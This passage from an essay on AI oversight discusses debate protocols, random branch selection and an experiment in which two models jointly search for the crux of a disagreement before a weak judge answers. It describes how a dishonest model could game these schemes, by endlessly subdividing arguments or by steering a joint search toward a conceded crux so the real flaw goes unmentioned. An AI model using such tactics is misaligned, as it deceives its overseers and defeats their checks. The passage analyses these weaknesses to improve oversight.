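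A researcher who had worked on debate objected that this was too weak, because if the judge can't trust any claim without examining it, a question with an enormous explanation would take an enormous number of debates. Demski replied that the argument was about questions with short explanations, and that for harder questions, developers could train one debate system, freeze it, and let the judge use it as an assistant while training the next.

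Shah raised a deeper problem. If every argument, true or false, has a reply that would convince the judge, then nothing in the game distinguishes honest play from dishonest play, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome. The unequal scores could even make things worse, because a challenger that had correctly identified the comparison group as poor might still concede at once to avoid losing two points to a clever false reply.

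Demski accepted the first point and conceded that the unequal scores would help only under rather strange assumptions, but still hoped that models in training would find honest objections more easily than dishonest ones.

Shah also made a concession about his argument that Demski's assumption already implied the weak version of factored cognition. He had reasoned that a chain of objections can be drawn as a tree. Demski responded by asking what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If Plato ate fish, then "fish" is the correct answer, but no argument can establish it, so ruling out bad arguments doesn't guarantee that a true answer has a good one.

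The discussion also showed how an opposing model can misuse the power to name sub-claims. One player says 2 + 2 = 4, because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The opponent says the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. The first player asks which of its steps is wrong. The opponent says it doesn't know, since the error may be deep in a huge tree, and asks the same question in return.

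If the debate moves to the opponent's argument, the opponent can divide it in the same way and keep doing so until time runs out. Shah preferred rules that make each side attack the other's claims. Without such rules, the judge could explore both arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

The training report needs a similar rule. The challenger should be able to add a missing consideration, such as the people the follow-up survey failed to reach. But it should have to say how that consideration undermines one of the model's four sub-claims, or the rule that connects them to the conclusion. Otherwise it could avoid addressing a sound report by presenting a long analysis of its own.

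### A random draw

A lottery can select a branch but can't propose the decomposition. Drawing at random requires no knowledge of the subject, persuasion can't affect the result, and a model that can't predict the draw can't prepare for it. But the draw is limited to the proposer's list, so it can't select a consideration that the list omits. A lottery is also poor at finding a single error, so it suits stable decompositions better than fragile ones.

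The official could combine a lottery with a challenger by tossing a coin before each debate, letting the challenger select the branches if it lands heads and drawing them at random if it lands tails. Her chance of catching a false report would then be at least half that of the better method. An honest model with a stable tree can defend every branch, so it should win either way.

### Both models together

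In all the arrangements so far, the two models have opposite goals or don't talk to each other. Jiang and colleagues had two models look for the crux together. Each model reads the other's argument, names what it takes to be the crux, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

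The researchers took difficult multiple-choice questions from three collections, covering graduate-level science and many other subjects. Two models answered each question separately, and the researchers kept 620 cases in which the models disagreed and one of them was right. The disagreements were therefore real, whereas many debate experiments assign one side a false answer to defend.

They compared the joint search with a debate, in which neither model could change its answer, and with separate advice, in which each model argued for its answer without seeing the other's argument. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, rarely knew the answers themselves.

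| Share of answers that were right | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate advice | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Joint search | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better model of the pair, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The joint search beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and eight of those differences were statistically clear. But debate was a weak baseline, given that one of the two answers was always right and a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%.

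Separate advice is a better comparison, and the result against it depends on the pair of models. Joint search was 13 points ahead with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 but almost three points behind with GPT-4o and Claude. On the hardest questions, from the test Humanity's Last Exam, judges advised by GPT-4o and Claude reached the right answer about 38% of the time with joint search and about 57% of the time with separate advice.

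The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always adopted whatever they agreed on. The scores therefore mostly measure how often two models settle on the right answer, and give little evidence about whether a weak judge can check a crux.

It is also unclear whether finding the crux made the models converge. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded decisions, and in 36% of them it moved from the right answer to the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Claude dominated the pair's results because GPT-4o changed its answer so easily. An overseer who knew that Claude was usually better could have been right more often by accepting Claude's first answer. With the other pair, the joint search beat the better model by less than three points.

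The models' stated confidence gave little warning of mistakes either. The researchers treated "high" confidence as a 75% probability and scored each decision by its squared error, so lower scores are better. A model that always reported high confidence would score about 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The average scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.14 for right decisions and from 0.41 to 0.55 for wrong ones, so the models must often have been confident when they were wrong.

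Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge for the first pair and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone. The weakest scored an average of 6.3 points higher with joint search than with debate, while the other two scored 3.7 and 2.8 points higher with debate. The researchers suggest that a stronger judge can learn from the conflict between opposing arguments, while a weak one finds agreement easier to follow.

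Those findings support using joint search when an official can't follow a technical debate and has good reason to trust both models. Jiang and colleagues think joint search and debate are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they assumed the models were reliable and did not test a dishonest one. They also did not train models with joint search, so it is unknown whether rewarding agreement would teach models to find the truth or just to agree.

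Another danger is that both models start with the same mistake and so have no disagreement to resolve. The experiment did not test this, because it used only questions that one of the two models got right at the start.

A strategic model would have an easier task in a joint search than in a debate, because in a joint search the model helps decide what the disagreement is about. It could name the treatment of missing earnings records as the crux, concede that point, and persuade the other model to accept the report without either of them mentioning the comparison group.
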